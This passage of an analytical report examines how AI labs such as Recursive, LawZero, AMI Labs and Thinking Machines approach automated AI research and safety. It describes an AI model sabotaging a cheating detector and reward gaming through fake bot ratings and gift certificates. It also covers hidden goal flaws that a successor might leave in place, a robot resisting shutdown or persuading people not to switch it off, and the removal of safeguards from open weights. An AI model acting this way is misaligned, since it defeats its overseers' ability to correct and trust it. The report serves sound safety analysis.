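Here *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 12. Even if the code took no time, the project would be only 1.67 times faster. If AI also chose the idea and judged the result instantly, the experiment would still take 12 days, so the project would be at most 2.5 times faster.

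Tworek says cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make research 30 times faster. For a whole project to speed up that much, running the experiment and judging its results would have to fit into the same day. This is possible for a model that trains in five minutes, but not for a frontier model that trains for weeks. Running independent experiments at the same time helps, but each one still takes as long as before.

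Human review can also become the slowest step. Dean reports that Discovery Loop ran more than 5,000 automated improvement loops in about three months. That is nearly 80 per working day, or almost two for each of its 43 employees. Some of these loops may be tiny, but people who also have other work cannot examine that many closely, so programs presumably judge most of them.

As AI speeds up the other steps of research, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, which gives a lab a stronger commercial reason to reduce it. A company could lose much of its oversight this way without deciding to give it up.

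Tworek seems to recognise part of the problem. AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation* presents "There is no way to outsource your understanding" as the lesson of a conversation with him. That lesson is hard to reconcile with a fully automated loop, which could produce results that nobody at the lab understands.

### Could automated researchers solve alignment?

The strongest safety argument for these labs is that AI could do alignment research too. OpenAI's Superalignment team had this plan in 2023. If thousands of copies of one good automated researcher can run at once, a field with few human experts could quickly have plenty of researchers.

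Clune says he and colleagues at Recursive have already used automated methods to make AI safer. He cites Rainbow Teaming, which generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Developers can then train the model to resist them. This work suits automation because a program can score the results by the share of hostile prompts that succeed and can run the whole cycle overnight.

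But the score covers only the failures that the search can provoke. If an automated researcher changes a model's training and the model then admits to wrongdoing half as often, it may be behaving better or hiding more, and the score would be the same either way. A lower score in bits per byte is much less ambiguous.

Recursive chose its June tasks because they had "clear metrics, relatively low variance" and graders it could protect against cheating. Discovery Loop says its method should work for any learning loop "with measurable outcomes". Many capability problems fit these descriptions, but the hardest alignment problems do not. An automated lab will therefore tend to speed up capabilities more than safety, even if its founders care equally about both. It could correct for this by devoting more of its computing power and staff time to safety, but none of the three labs has published a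 commitment to do so.

The automated researcher must also be trustworthy. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, the model that researchers had taught how to cheat sometimes tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. An automated alignment researcher would build tools of this kind.

A lab doesn't need to trust an AI that does research if people can check its work. Checking might work for a new test or a short piece of code. It works less well for a claim that the next model has good values, because the people checking would have to solve much of the alignment problem themselves.

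Errors could also pass from one system to the next. Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a hidden flaw in its goals, and any flaw persists once it appears. After 20 generations, the chance of a flawed system is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The chance would be lower if later generations could find and repair the flaw. But a flawed system might also check its successor, and it could have a reason to leave the flaw in place.

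### Socher's reasons not to worry

Socher answered such fears at a conference on 7 December 2026, saying that self-improvement is gradual and needs computing power, and that even a factory of robots making robots would need supplies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). This is a good reply to stories about robots that multiply overnight, but it is less relevant to software, which can improve on computers that companies have already built and are quickly adding to.

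He also argued that people stay in control because Recursive defines the rewards and the environments in which its AI improves. His own example undermines this. If a company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, he said, the quickest way is to create a million bots that call the service line and give top marks. If the company then requires real customers, the AI gives each caller a $1,000 gift certificate for a perfect rating. In both cases people define the reward, and the AI raises the score without improving the service. Byrnes made the same objection to Silver's adjustable rewards.

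Socher expects the profit motive to solve misalignment, because a company will turn off an AI that is badly misaligned. This probably works for gift certificates, which cost the company money and show up in its accounts. It offers less protection when the harm falls on outsiders or appears too late. Lichtenberg adds that Socher assumes the AI can be turned off.

Recursive released Flint, a 40-billion-parameter coding model that people can run on their laptops, and Socher hopes that seeing it will dispel some fears. Outsiders can study the open model, but Recursive cannot switch off the copies they have downloaded. A small coding model is also poor evidence that a much more capable self-improving system would be safe.

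Socher said of proposals to slow down AI development that a pause for everyone would mainly serve the companies in the lead. He may be right about their motives, but he runs a company that is trying to catch up, so he also has a stake in whether there is a pause.

### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence on automated research comes from the large companies, which have more computing power and better models than the neolabs. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic, which benefits from a high estimate, based the figure on ratings by its own models.

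METR assessed the effect on Anthropic's progress in November and found that the rate had roughly doubled since October 2025, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty", according to Salvaggio. On these estimates, if the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI assistance would have been 1.2, so AI assistance raised it by about two-thirds.

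That is a large effect, though far below Tworek's factor of 30. Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and removed the evidence METR considered most useful, saying competitors could learn from it. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than Anthropic's own estimate, but outsiders cannot check it properly.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually strong score by one of its Gemini 4 models to more computing power and organisational investment. This fits the 30-day example, in which much faster coding made only a modest difference to the whole project.

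Less than two months later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true if the effect appeared after the October measurements, or if he was using the term loosely to mean any help from AI. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it includes figures and his remark does not. But Anthropic's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the October figures may already be out of date.

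This evidence makes the three labs' plan look realistic, at least as a way to speed up AI research, but it offers much less support for the hope that automated research will solve alignment. Anthropic's 26% covers all research and development, so it doesn't measure how much alignment work Claude led or how good that work was. Evan Hubinger's remark about the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence came in September, the month after Claude reached 26%.

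## LawZero, Softmax and other labs that begin from alignment

A lab that automates AI research has to trust AI agents with work that few people can check. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern deep learning, thinks an AI with its own goals is unsuited to this work. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build an AI that only explains and predicts. LawZero has no investors, so it isn't a neolab in the usual sense. Unlike SSI, which has published nothing, it has described its plan at length.

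### Donors, then governments

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. According to LawZero (2025), he was responding to evidence that the most capable models were developing dangerous behaviour, including deception and self-preservation. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, until ChatGPT made those beliefs too hard to sustain.

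LawZero started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, as Waters (2025) reported in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. A later Gates Foundation grant took the total above $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. By 2026 LawZero had about 30 employees. On 27 July 2026, the day Nvidia and SSI announced their partnership, LawZero (2026) said that Nvidia had also donated computing resources to it.

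Far more money came in September, when Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that LawZero had secured the full amount, but LawZero's own announcement (2026) used the words "up to", so it may receive less. Even the full amount, a little over US$200 million, is less than 3% of what SSI has raised. LawZero will spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

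LawZero has said it chose a non-profit structure to insulate itself from "market and government pressures". The governments of Canada and Germany are now set to provide most of its money, and they want more from it than safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity and build AI "on Canadian terms". When the two countries launched an alliance in February to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, they named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

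These aims haven't conflicted with safety so far, but they could if a government wanted a useful national AI model before the safety research was ready. LawZero relies on its board and an advisory council to keep it to its mission. The council's first member is former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven.

### An AI that wants nothing

LawZero's plan comes from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper published four months before the organisation launched. It argues that to escape human control, an AI needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. A completely paralysed person may be very intelligent but cannot act. A chess program has the goal of winning but knows nothing outside chess.

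The researchers want to build an intelligent system that has no goals and can do only one thing, which is to give the probability that a statement is true. They call this design Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world but has no stake in what happens. Of the usual meanings of "safe", this is closest to a system with limits. But the main limit is on its goals, so in principle its builders could still make it as intelligent as they can.

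Bengio and his colleagues think both of the main ways to train AI tend to give it goals. Reinforcement learning does so directly, by rewarding results. Language models acquire goals, including staying alive, by imitating people. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, sees imitation as a reason for today's language models to behave decently. The two views are compatible, since a model can pick up both kindness and ambition from the same human text. But Bengio worries more as systems become more powerful, because ordinary human flaws do more damage in someone with great power.

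Scientist AI would still learn from human writing, but it would treat the writing as evidence. Suppose its data includes the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". A language model learns to produce sentences like it. Scientist AI would record that a particular person wrote the sentence on a particular date, then consider whether the claim is true, the writer was mistaken, or the writer had a reason to mislead. A user could then ask how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what a person would say about it.

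The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The system doesn't settle on the best theory. It keeps many and gives each a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The first factor favours simple theories and the second favours those that fit the evidence. If two theories fit the evidence equally well but one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

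### The oil-eating microbe

These weights matter most when Scientist AI works as a guardrail, a system that checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose an AI agent wants to release a new microbe to clean up an oil spill. Scientist AI has three theories about what the microbe will do:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of serious harm if true | Contribution to the average |
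|---|---|---|---|
| It dies when the oil runs out | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| It survives in small numbers | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| It spreads and feeds on plankton | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0200 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.0232** |

The average chance of harm across the theories is about 2.3%, and 86% of that comes from the least likely theory. A system that relied only on the theory it rated most likely would put the chance at 0.1%. The researchers consider such overconfidence a common fault of ordinary training, which doesn't reward a model for keeping a second explanation once it has one that fits.

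The guardrail also needs a threshold. If the estimated chance of harm is 2%, a 1% threshold would block the release and a 5% threshold would allow it. The threshold should be lower for worse harms, since a 2% risk may be acceptable for a ruined beach but not for a collapsed ocean food chain.

The total risk also depends on how often the agent acts. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, disaster is almost certain. At 0.1% per action, the chance is still 63%. To keep the total risk to about 1%, the threshold would have to be 0.001% per action.

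A threshold that low would block the microbe even if everyone were sure that the safest theory was true, and it would probably block many other useful actions too. The guardrail would also have to estimate very small probabilities correctly. A theory with a weight of only one in 40,000 would reach the threshold by itself if it implied a 40% chance of harm, so the guardrail could not safely overlook it.

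The researchers also suggest a stricter rule, under which the guardrail rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory or reading of the safety rules says it is dangerous. The plankton theory might then stop the release even with a 5% threshold for the average. This rule protects people from a disaster that an average can hide, but somebody has to decide how plausible a theory must be before it can block an action.

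An experiment can sometimes settle the matter. Suppose a test in a tank has a 90% chance of leaving the plankton unharmed if either of the first two theories is true, and a 10% chance if the third is. If the plankton survive, the third theory's weight falls from 5% to about 0.6%, and the average chance of harm falls to just under 0.6%. If they die, the average chance of harm rises to about 13%. Scientist AI could propose the experiments likely to be most informative about which theory is right. People could carry them out, so the research would not need an AI agent.

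The method is weakest when the right theory is missing. If the system never generates the plankton theory, its weight goes to the other two and the average falls to 0.34%, below the 1% threshold. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. A searcher can guess where the next mountain is but can never be sure they have found them all.

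The suggested remedies are to give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, and to use a more cautious threshold when its estimates are uncertain. The first should help with familiar dangers, but neither does much about dangers nobody has thought of, which a superintelligent agent is more likely than anyone else to come up with.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

The most obvious objection to Scientist AI is that somebody could easily give it a goal. A short program could prompt it to predict what an agent would do next to make as much money as possible, carry out the answer, feed back the result and repeat. Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own, but it and the program together would be an agent.

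Bengio and his colleagues describe this danger and propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. This could stop an ordinary customer, but a thief who stole the model or a government that owned it could run it without the second copy. The researchers accept that technical measures are not enough and that laws and treaties are also needed. "Safe by design" therefore applies to the predictor, and much less to what people may build with it.

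A predictor can also influence the world without any help. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a bank is to fail this month. If the published answer is 5%, customers leave their money in the bank and it probably survives. If the answer is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. Either forecast would prove reasonable, so a system trained only to be accurate could give either one, and a system with a hidden preference could choose between them.

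The 2025 paper's solution is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. That question has only one correct answer, and the system gains no influence by giving it, but the forecast may be wrong once people do see it. In LawZero's more recent design, a separate program chooses between such forecasts using rules that people can inspect, though somebody still has to write those rules.

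A goal that appears inside the predictor by accident is harder to rule out. The 2025 paper argues that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one and so get less weight. This argument is good against elaborate plots but weaker against a simple goal, which may take few bits to describe, especially in a system that must already understand planning to predict people. The researchers say this threat needs more study, and they returned to it in 2026.

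### How rare are dangerous predictors?

In July 2026, LawZero researchers and outside collaborators set out a more mathematical case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026). They require that training never judge the system by the effects of its own predictions. If the system forecasts a flood and officials evacuate a town, how well the evacuation went cannot affect the training run that produced the forecast. The flood may enter the data for a later version, but only as one more fact to explain.

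This is almost the opposite of David Silver's plan at Ineffable Intelligence to use grounded rewards, which depend on real-world results. Bengio thinks such rewards teach a system to steer events. Both could be right, in which case Silver's method would produce a more capable agent and Bengio's would produce a safer adviser.

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by chance, but the 2026 paper argues that this is very unlikely for harms that take many steps. Suppose an agent is trying to make a biological weapon and needs the guardrail to approve 20 separate purchases. A predictor that makes random mistakes would approve some and block others, but to let the whole plan through, it would have to underestimate the danger all 20 times.

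The researchers turn this into a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors were sorted into groups by how well they do in training, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

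These values are illustrative. The researchers prove that the bound follows from their assumptions and argue separately that *R* and *C* should both be small, but they don't measure either for a real system. Their argument that *R* is small depends on many errors rarely occurring together. If each of the 20 purchases had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of all 20 being approved would be one in 10²⁰. But errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treated one supplier as completely trustworthy might approve every purchase from it.

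The paper answers that such a pattern should be rare whatever causes it, including a hidden goal. This is easy to believe of random neural networks, which can hardly do anything complicated. The argument holds only if it is also true of networks that predict well enough to be useful, which experiments would have to test.

The paper explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, agents built on top of the predictor, several predictors working together, and errors caused by too little data. A company that sold Scientist AI would probably face all of these. The researchers also accept that the predictor might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

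The researchers also lack a finished method for a more basic step, sorting the training data into established facts and things people have said. The safety argument depends on this step, which they call contextualization, but they have only listed what it must achieve. When in doubt, the system should treat a sentence as somebody's claim. This is sensible, but most human knowledge reaches us as claims, so the predictor would have to work out much of what is true from a fairly small set of measurements, proofs and program results.

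Even so, LawZero has come closer than SSI or Ineffable to meeting RESI's standard of specifying exact safety properties in advance. The paper defines a dangerous predictor and lists its assumptions, so critics can see which ones to challenge.

### Whether it would work at full size

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about AI safety had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. So far the case for that solution is mostly theoretical. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried its methods for finding and weighting theories only on short, specialised theories, using neural networks much smaller than those behind the leading models. The 2026 paper contains theorems and arguments but no experiments with a working Scientist AI.

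In one experiment listed by LawZero, researchers interfered with the internal activity of language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence had been disturbed. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of interference, one of which developers have used during training. A model that can detect training might behave well only during training. LawZero's solution is to build a system with no motive to do so, but the experiment didn't test whether that works.

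Bengio and his colleagues argue that a Scientist AI's estimates should move closer to the correct probabilities as it gets more computing power. Ordinary language models, by contrast, have shown more deception as developers trained them with more computing power. If the argument holds, a company would not have to choose between a more capable system and a safer one. But the guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power, which leaves open how much would be enough and how large the errors would be before then.

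"Correct" here means only the best estimate that the available data and the system's starting assumptions allow. If the data contains no sign that the oil-eating microbe attacks plankton, a perfect Scientist AI could still approve the microbe's release.

LawZero eventually wants to train Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that began as a language model might keep the human goals it had picked up. Training from scratch gives up the head start that other labs get from existing models. In the meantime, LawZero's 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model into a simpler guardrail, so that it would be ready if dangerous agents arrived early. This is prudent, but the guardrail would be built from the kind of model the lab distrusts.

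### Competing with agents

Companies want agents because agents can do whole jobs, and a system that only gives probabilities may look like a poor substitute. Bengio and his colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries favours AI that acts more independently, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a system without goals can provide many of AI's benefits, such as new medicines.

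That hope was easier to hold in early 2025, before agents took on much of the AI research at Anthropic. A company that gave up such agents now would lose something it already relies on. The argument is still somewhat persuasive in fields such as medicine, where the hard part is often finding out what is true and people are willing to run the experiments themselves.

The guardrail is probably the easiest part of the plan for companies to adopt, because they can keep their agents. But the 2025 paper says a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find ways round it. LawZero, or whoever builds the guardrail, therefore has to keep up with the most capable agents in the world. For the companies, running a second model of that quality on every action could roughly double the computing bill, and each blocked action is one the customer wanted.

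The last use LawZero proposes for Scientist AI is to help people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An agent asked to design its own successor might hide a backdoor in the code, but a predictor with no goals would have no reason to. SSI's founders began by promising a safe superintelligence, while Bengio and his colleagues treat it as an open question whether one is possible. One reason they give for building one is that people might need it to defend themselves against a dangerous system made by somebody else.

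### Softmax and organic alignment

Emmett Shear launched Softmax in 2025 with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. Softmax expects AIs to have goals and studies how they might come to share them with others. This is close to the opposite of Bengio's approach at LawZero, which aims to build an AI with no goals.

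Softmax calls this organic alignment and compares it to the cells of a body, which have their own needs but work for the body because they depend on it to survive. Shear thinks that attempts to control a very capable AI from above will eventually fail, and that an AI that sees itself as part of a group with people would not need that kind of control. This is closest to the usual meaning of "safe" as having good values, except that the AI would develop those values through its relationships instead of getting them from its designers. Softmax explores the idea by using reinforcement learning to train simple agents in simulated worlds, where they can do better by cooperating.

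The comparison with cells offers only limited comfort. Cells in a body have little to gain by defecting, because they share nearly all their genes and most cannot survive alone. Some defect anyway, which is how cancer starts, and the body has an immune system to find and kill them. An AI would share no genes with people and might be able to survive without them.

Bengio and colleagues gave a general reason to doubt that people and superintelligent agents would go on cooperating, though they did not discuss Softmax. Partnerships tend to last while each side needs the other or could hurt it. A predator that ate all its prey would starve, but an invasive species can wipe out a native one it does not need. Bengio and colleagues think a superintelligence would be more like the invasive species, because companies are designing AI to do what people do now.

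Experiments with simulated agents of roughly equal strength can't settle this, however well the agents cooperate. A more informative experiment would make one agent steadily stronger until it no longer gained anything from the others, then test how it treated them.

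## AMI Labs, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI: other accounts of safe AI

Some well-known neolabs promise safe or useful AI without promising a safe superintelligence. AMI Labs says on its website that it is building systems that understand the real world and are "controllable and safe". Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives the company's mission as "to build AI that extends human will and judgment". Reflection AI wants to "build superintelligence and make it accessible to everyone".

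Only Reflection mentions superintelligence, on a page that does not mention safety. AMI's home page and Thinking Machines' safety statement do not use the word "superintelligence". But all three labs want to build much more capable AI, so their views on how to keep it safe matter.

### LeCun's planning machine

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Less than a month after LeCun announced his departure, Smith (2025) reported that he was in talks to raise money for a new company at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch. LeCun dislikes the term artificial general intelligence for much the same reason as Sutskever. He said in a talk excerpted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* that human intelligence "is actually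 quite specialized".

In the same talk, LeCun said that AI systems should be safe by design, and that language models are safe only through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. For example, a company can train a language model to refuse requests for a bomb recipe, but the model still contains the information, and an unusually worded request may elicit it. LeCun wants a system that cannot choose a forbidden action, however the request is worded.

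He set out the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. One part of the system estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors. A world model predicts how each possible action would change that state. A cost module gives better predicted states lower scores, and a planner searches for the actions with the lowest total score.

The cost module has two parts. Designers write the first, the intrinsic cost, and the system cannot change it. For a robot, the paper suggests costs for damage, a low battery and the pain of people nearby. The second part is a critic, which learns from experience to estimate the intrinsic cost further ahead than the world model can predict.

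According to AMI's home page, much of what sensors record is unpredictable, so the company's world models will predict an abstract summary and ignore the rest. For example, a robot carrying a cup past a window has to predict where the cup will go, but not how every leaf outside will move. This saves a lot of computation, but the planner can then avoid only the harms that show up in the summary.

### A robot with a kitchen knife

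A simple version of the planning problem is easy to write down. Let *s*₀ be the state of the world now, *a*ₜ the action at step *t*, f the world model and C the cost. Each guardrail gᵢ is a number that must not rise above zero. The planner chooses the actions that

minimise C(*s*₁) + C(*s*₂) + … + C(*s*ₙ)

subject to *s*ₜ₊₁ = f(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) and gᵢ(*s*ₜ) ≤ 0 for every step *t* and every guardrail *i*

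Suppose a household robot has to move a knife from the counter to the dishwasher while a child plays on the floor between them. The robot plans 60 seconds ahead, with a one-point penalty for every second before the knife is in the dishwasher. One guardrail keeps the robot at least a metre from any person while it holds a knife. For this guardrail, g is one metre minus the distance to the nearest person.

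| Plan | Cost | Closest the knife comes to the child | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 8 | 0.4 m | No |
| Go round the table | 14 | 1.5 m | Yes |
| Wait until the child leaves | 40 | 3 m | Yes |
| Leave the knife on the counter | 60 | 2 m | Yes |

The cheapest plan breaks the guardrail, so the robot goes round the table.

LeCun's 2022 paper adds all its costs together, which protects the child less well. If coming too close only added five points, walking past the child would total 13 points, and the robot would take that route instead of the 14-point detour. AMI's home page describes planning "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests fixed limits that no saving in time can outweigh.

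Fixed limits also have a drawback. If the child runs up to the robot, every plan, including standing still, may briefly break the guardrail. The designers have to decide in advance what the robot should do then, for example, lower the knife and freeze.

The planning method has worked in a laboratory. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a team at Meta that included LeCun and Mike Rabbat, now an AMI co-founder, trained a world model on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. They then gave a robot arm a picture of the desired result. The arm chose the actions whose predicted result best matched the picture, carried out the first one and planned again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

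That experiment provides little evidence about safety by design, because its cost function measured only the arm's distance from its goal. AMI promises open publications and open-source software, but its home page includes neither a definition of a guardrail nor results for a system that uses one.

### A child under a blanket

The guardrail on the knife depends on what the robot classifies as a person. Engineers can measure a distance exactly, but no one can exactly define a person in terms of camera pixels, so the robot has to learn the concept from examples. If the child hides under a blanket and the robot classifies the shape as laundry, it will carry the knife straight past and detect no violation of its guardrail.

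The planner makes such mistakes more likely to matter. Suppose the robot compares 10,000 plans, and 5,000 of them are shortcuts that take the knife too close to the child. If its model wrongly rates one shortcut in 1,000 as safe, it will let through about five. If the errors are independent, the chance that it lets through at least one is over 99%. Shortcuts score well, so the planner will probably choose one of the five. A better planner searches more plans, so it comes across more of the model's mistakes.

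Engineers can reduce this risk. Under LawZero's stricter rule, which blocks an action if it is dangerous according to any sufficiently plausible theory, the robot would treat the lump under the blanket as a possible child. But the rule would also stop the robot from doing a lot of the laundry.

In a LinkedIn post in August 2025, LeCun gave simple examples of guardrails, such as not running people over, but he also wanted submission to humans and empathy to be key guardrails. A robot with a distance sensor and a decent detector can check whether it is about to hit a person. To submit to humans and empathize with them, it would need to know what people want and how they feel, which is harder than recognizing a person.

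Steven Byrnes centred his 2023 critique of the 2022 paper on this, two years before he made a similar argument against Silver and Sutton. He noted that the paper offers only brief ideas about the intrinsic cost. Designers know how to write a cost for a low battery, because a sensor measures the charge, but they don't know how to write one for other people's pain. Byrnes argued that a system whose working drives were mostly about its own energy, safety and curiosity would have reasons to seek power and escape human control. He thought the design could in principle produce a kind AI, but only after somebody solved this problem.

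The critic makes this harder because its learned estimates can be wrong in new situations, as Byrnes later said of the value function in Silver and Sutton's plan. So making one part of the system unchangeable doesn't determine the whole system's goals.

LeCun has answered such objections in general terms. He compares guardrails to the laws people have long used to shape each other's behaviour. He expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually, as they made jet engines reliable over decades. He also argues that a machine will not want to dominate or preserve itself unless somebody builds in that desire.

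Step-by-step improvement should work for the child under the blanket, because engineers can test the robot with blankets and a dummy, find the fault and retrain the detector. LeCun's point about self-preservation is weaker. In an online debate with him in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch it off, the robot has a reason to stop that person even without an instinct for survival, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

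LeCun replied that nobody sensible would build such a machine without safeguards. A guardrail could forbid the robot to touch its off switch. But a capable robot could also distract someone trying to switch it off, or talk them out of it, and a rule against that would have to define undue influence, which people disagree about. AMI's approach looks most promising for the uses its home page lists first, such as industrial process control, where the dangers mostly depend on temperatures, pressures and distances that instruments can measure.

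### AI that people train themselves

LeCun would have designers fix the guardrails in place before anyone uses the system, while Mira Murati's Thinking Machines wants an AI's users to keep shaping it. In its July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the company complains that most AI is "trained in a handful of places and then frozen". It wants AIs "as diverse and distributed as people themselves are".

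Thinking Machines reasons that the people who do the work know what AI should do. A nurse knows which ward alarms can safely be ignored, but a company training a general model does not. A hospital that can train its own model can build that knowledge into it. Thinking Machines also worries that only a few labs would otherwise understand AI well enough to govern it.

This comes closest to safety as obedience, with many owners for AI to obey. It has the usual weakness that an AI that extends a nurse's will can also extend a fraudster's. The mission also doesn't specify which the AI should follow when a person's "will and judgment" conflict, such as when someone wants something that their better judgment is against.

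It is also unclear how the mission would apply to a superintelligence. Thinking Machines says people acquire judgement through continuous contact with the work. If an AI does nearly all of a job better than its owner, the owner loses that contact and the judgement the AI is supposed to extend. Sutskever had the same worry about owners who only read their AI's reports and tell it to keep going.

Thinking Machines' main product is Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Customers supply their own data and decide how to score the model's answers, and the company runs the training on its computers. Customers can use the fine-tuned model, but Thinking Machines keeps the weights. It can watch for misuse, maintain some safeguards and cut a customer off. The company acknowledges that fine-tuning lets people do more harm than they could by just asking a model questions.

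Thinking Machines makes its money from Tinker, since it doesn't charge for its model, Inkling, according to The Next Web (2026). Inkling came out on 15 July 2026, and anyone can download it. It has 975 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses 41 billion of them for each piece of text, as Raschka explains. It accepts images and sound as well as text.

Inkling is well behind the leading models. FutureSearch reports that it first scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and ranked 13th of about 100 models. Since the index changed, Inkling's score has been about 25, compared with 54 for the fifth-best model. Thinking Machines acknowledged in its launch statement, quoted by Willison, that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but said it was a good base for customers to adapt.

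Some of Inkling's training data came from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). This is awkward because Thinking Machines warns that every model carries the assumptions and biases of those who trained it, and Inkling may have picked up some of Moonshot's. Customers can retrain the model to remove a bias, but only if they have noticed it. The Next Web reported that Thinking Machines intends to train its next model without data from other models.

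### How Thinking Machines decides what to release

Thinking Machines is unusually direct about the risks of releasing model weights. It says in its safety statement that a release cannot be undone, that criminals can use the weights like anyone else, and that releasing them indiscriminately "is not a safe path forward".

Thinking Machines proposes instead to widen access in stages. A few trusted users might get a new model first, so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers get the model. The public could then use it on the company's computers, where staff can watch for misuse. Fine-tuning through Tinker can come next, and release of the weights last, if at all. At each stage the company promises to choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

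Before it released Inkling, the company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. They did not find that Inkling would add meaningfully to the risk from open models already available to download.

The most useful test simulated people removing Inkling's safeguards. Thinking Machines trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them, then measured how much they helped with weapons and cyberattacks. These versions helped no more than existing open models. OpenAI had run a similar test on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b.

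This is the right kind of test for an open model, because a refusal that anyone can train away offers little protection. But the result depends on the testers' skill and the methods they knew. An attacker can use a better method two years later on the same weights, which Thinking Machines can no longer change.

The company hopes to remove some dangerous abilities before release by leaving certain documents out of the training data. In biology, much of the danger lies in specific laboratory details that a model has to get from documents. If it was never trained on those documents, retraining it to refuse fewer requests would not supply the details. Early experiments support the idea, although a user could still give the model the missing documents, and a very capable model might work out some of the details.

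Filtering is less promising for hacking. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to understand how an attacker could exploit it, so the useful and dangerous skills are much the same. Thinking Machines concedes that the two may be too hard to separate cleanly in some areas.

The safety statement does not specify what evidence would justify the next stage or what would pause the process, though the company promises a more detailed framework later. Until someone sets a threshold, "the evidence supports" can mean very different things. The company has still published more on safety than SSI has, and it has applied some of the statement to a real model.

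### Reflection's turn to openness

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in March 2024. In April 2026 Laskin said the company was worth $25 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*).

Reflection AI started with the goal of building superintelligence and adopted openness later. *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) announced the company's plan to build a superintelligent programmer and then extend its methods to all other work on a computer. It defined superintelligence as an autonomous system that does "most cognitive work on a computer". This standard is lower than the usual one because a system could meet it by working about as well as people do. The announcement did not mention releasing weights.

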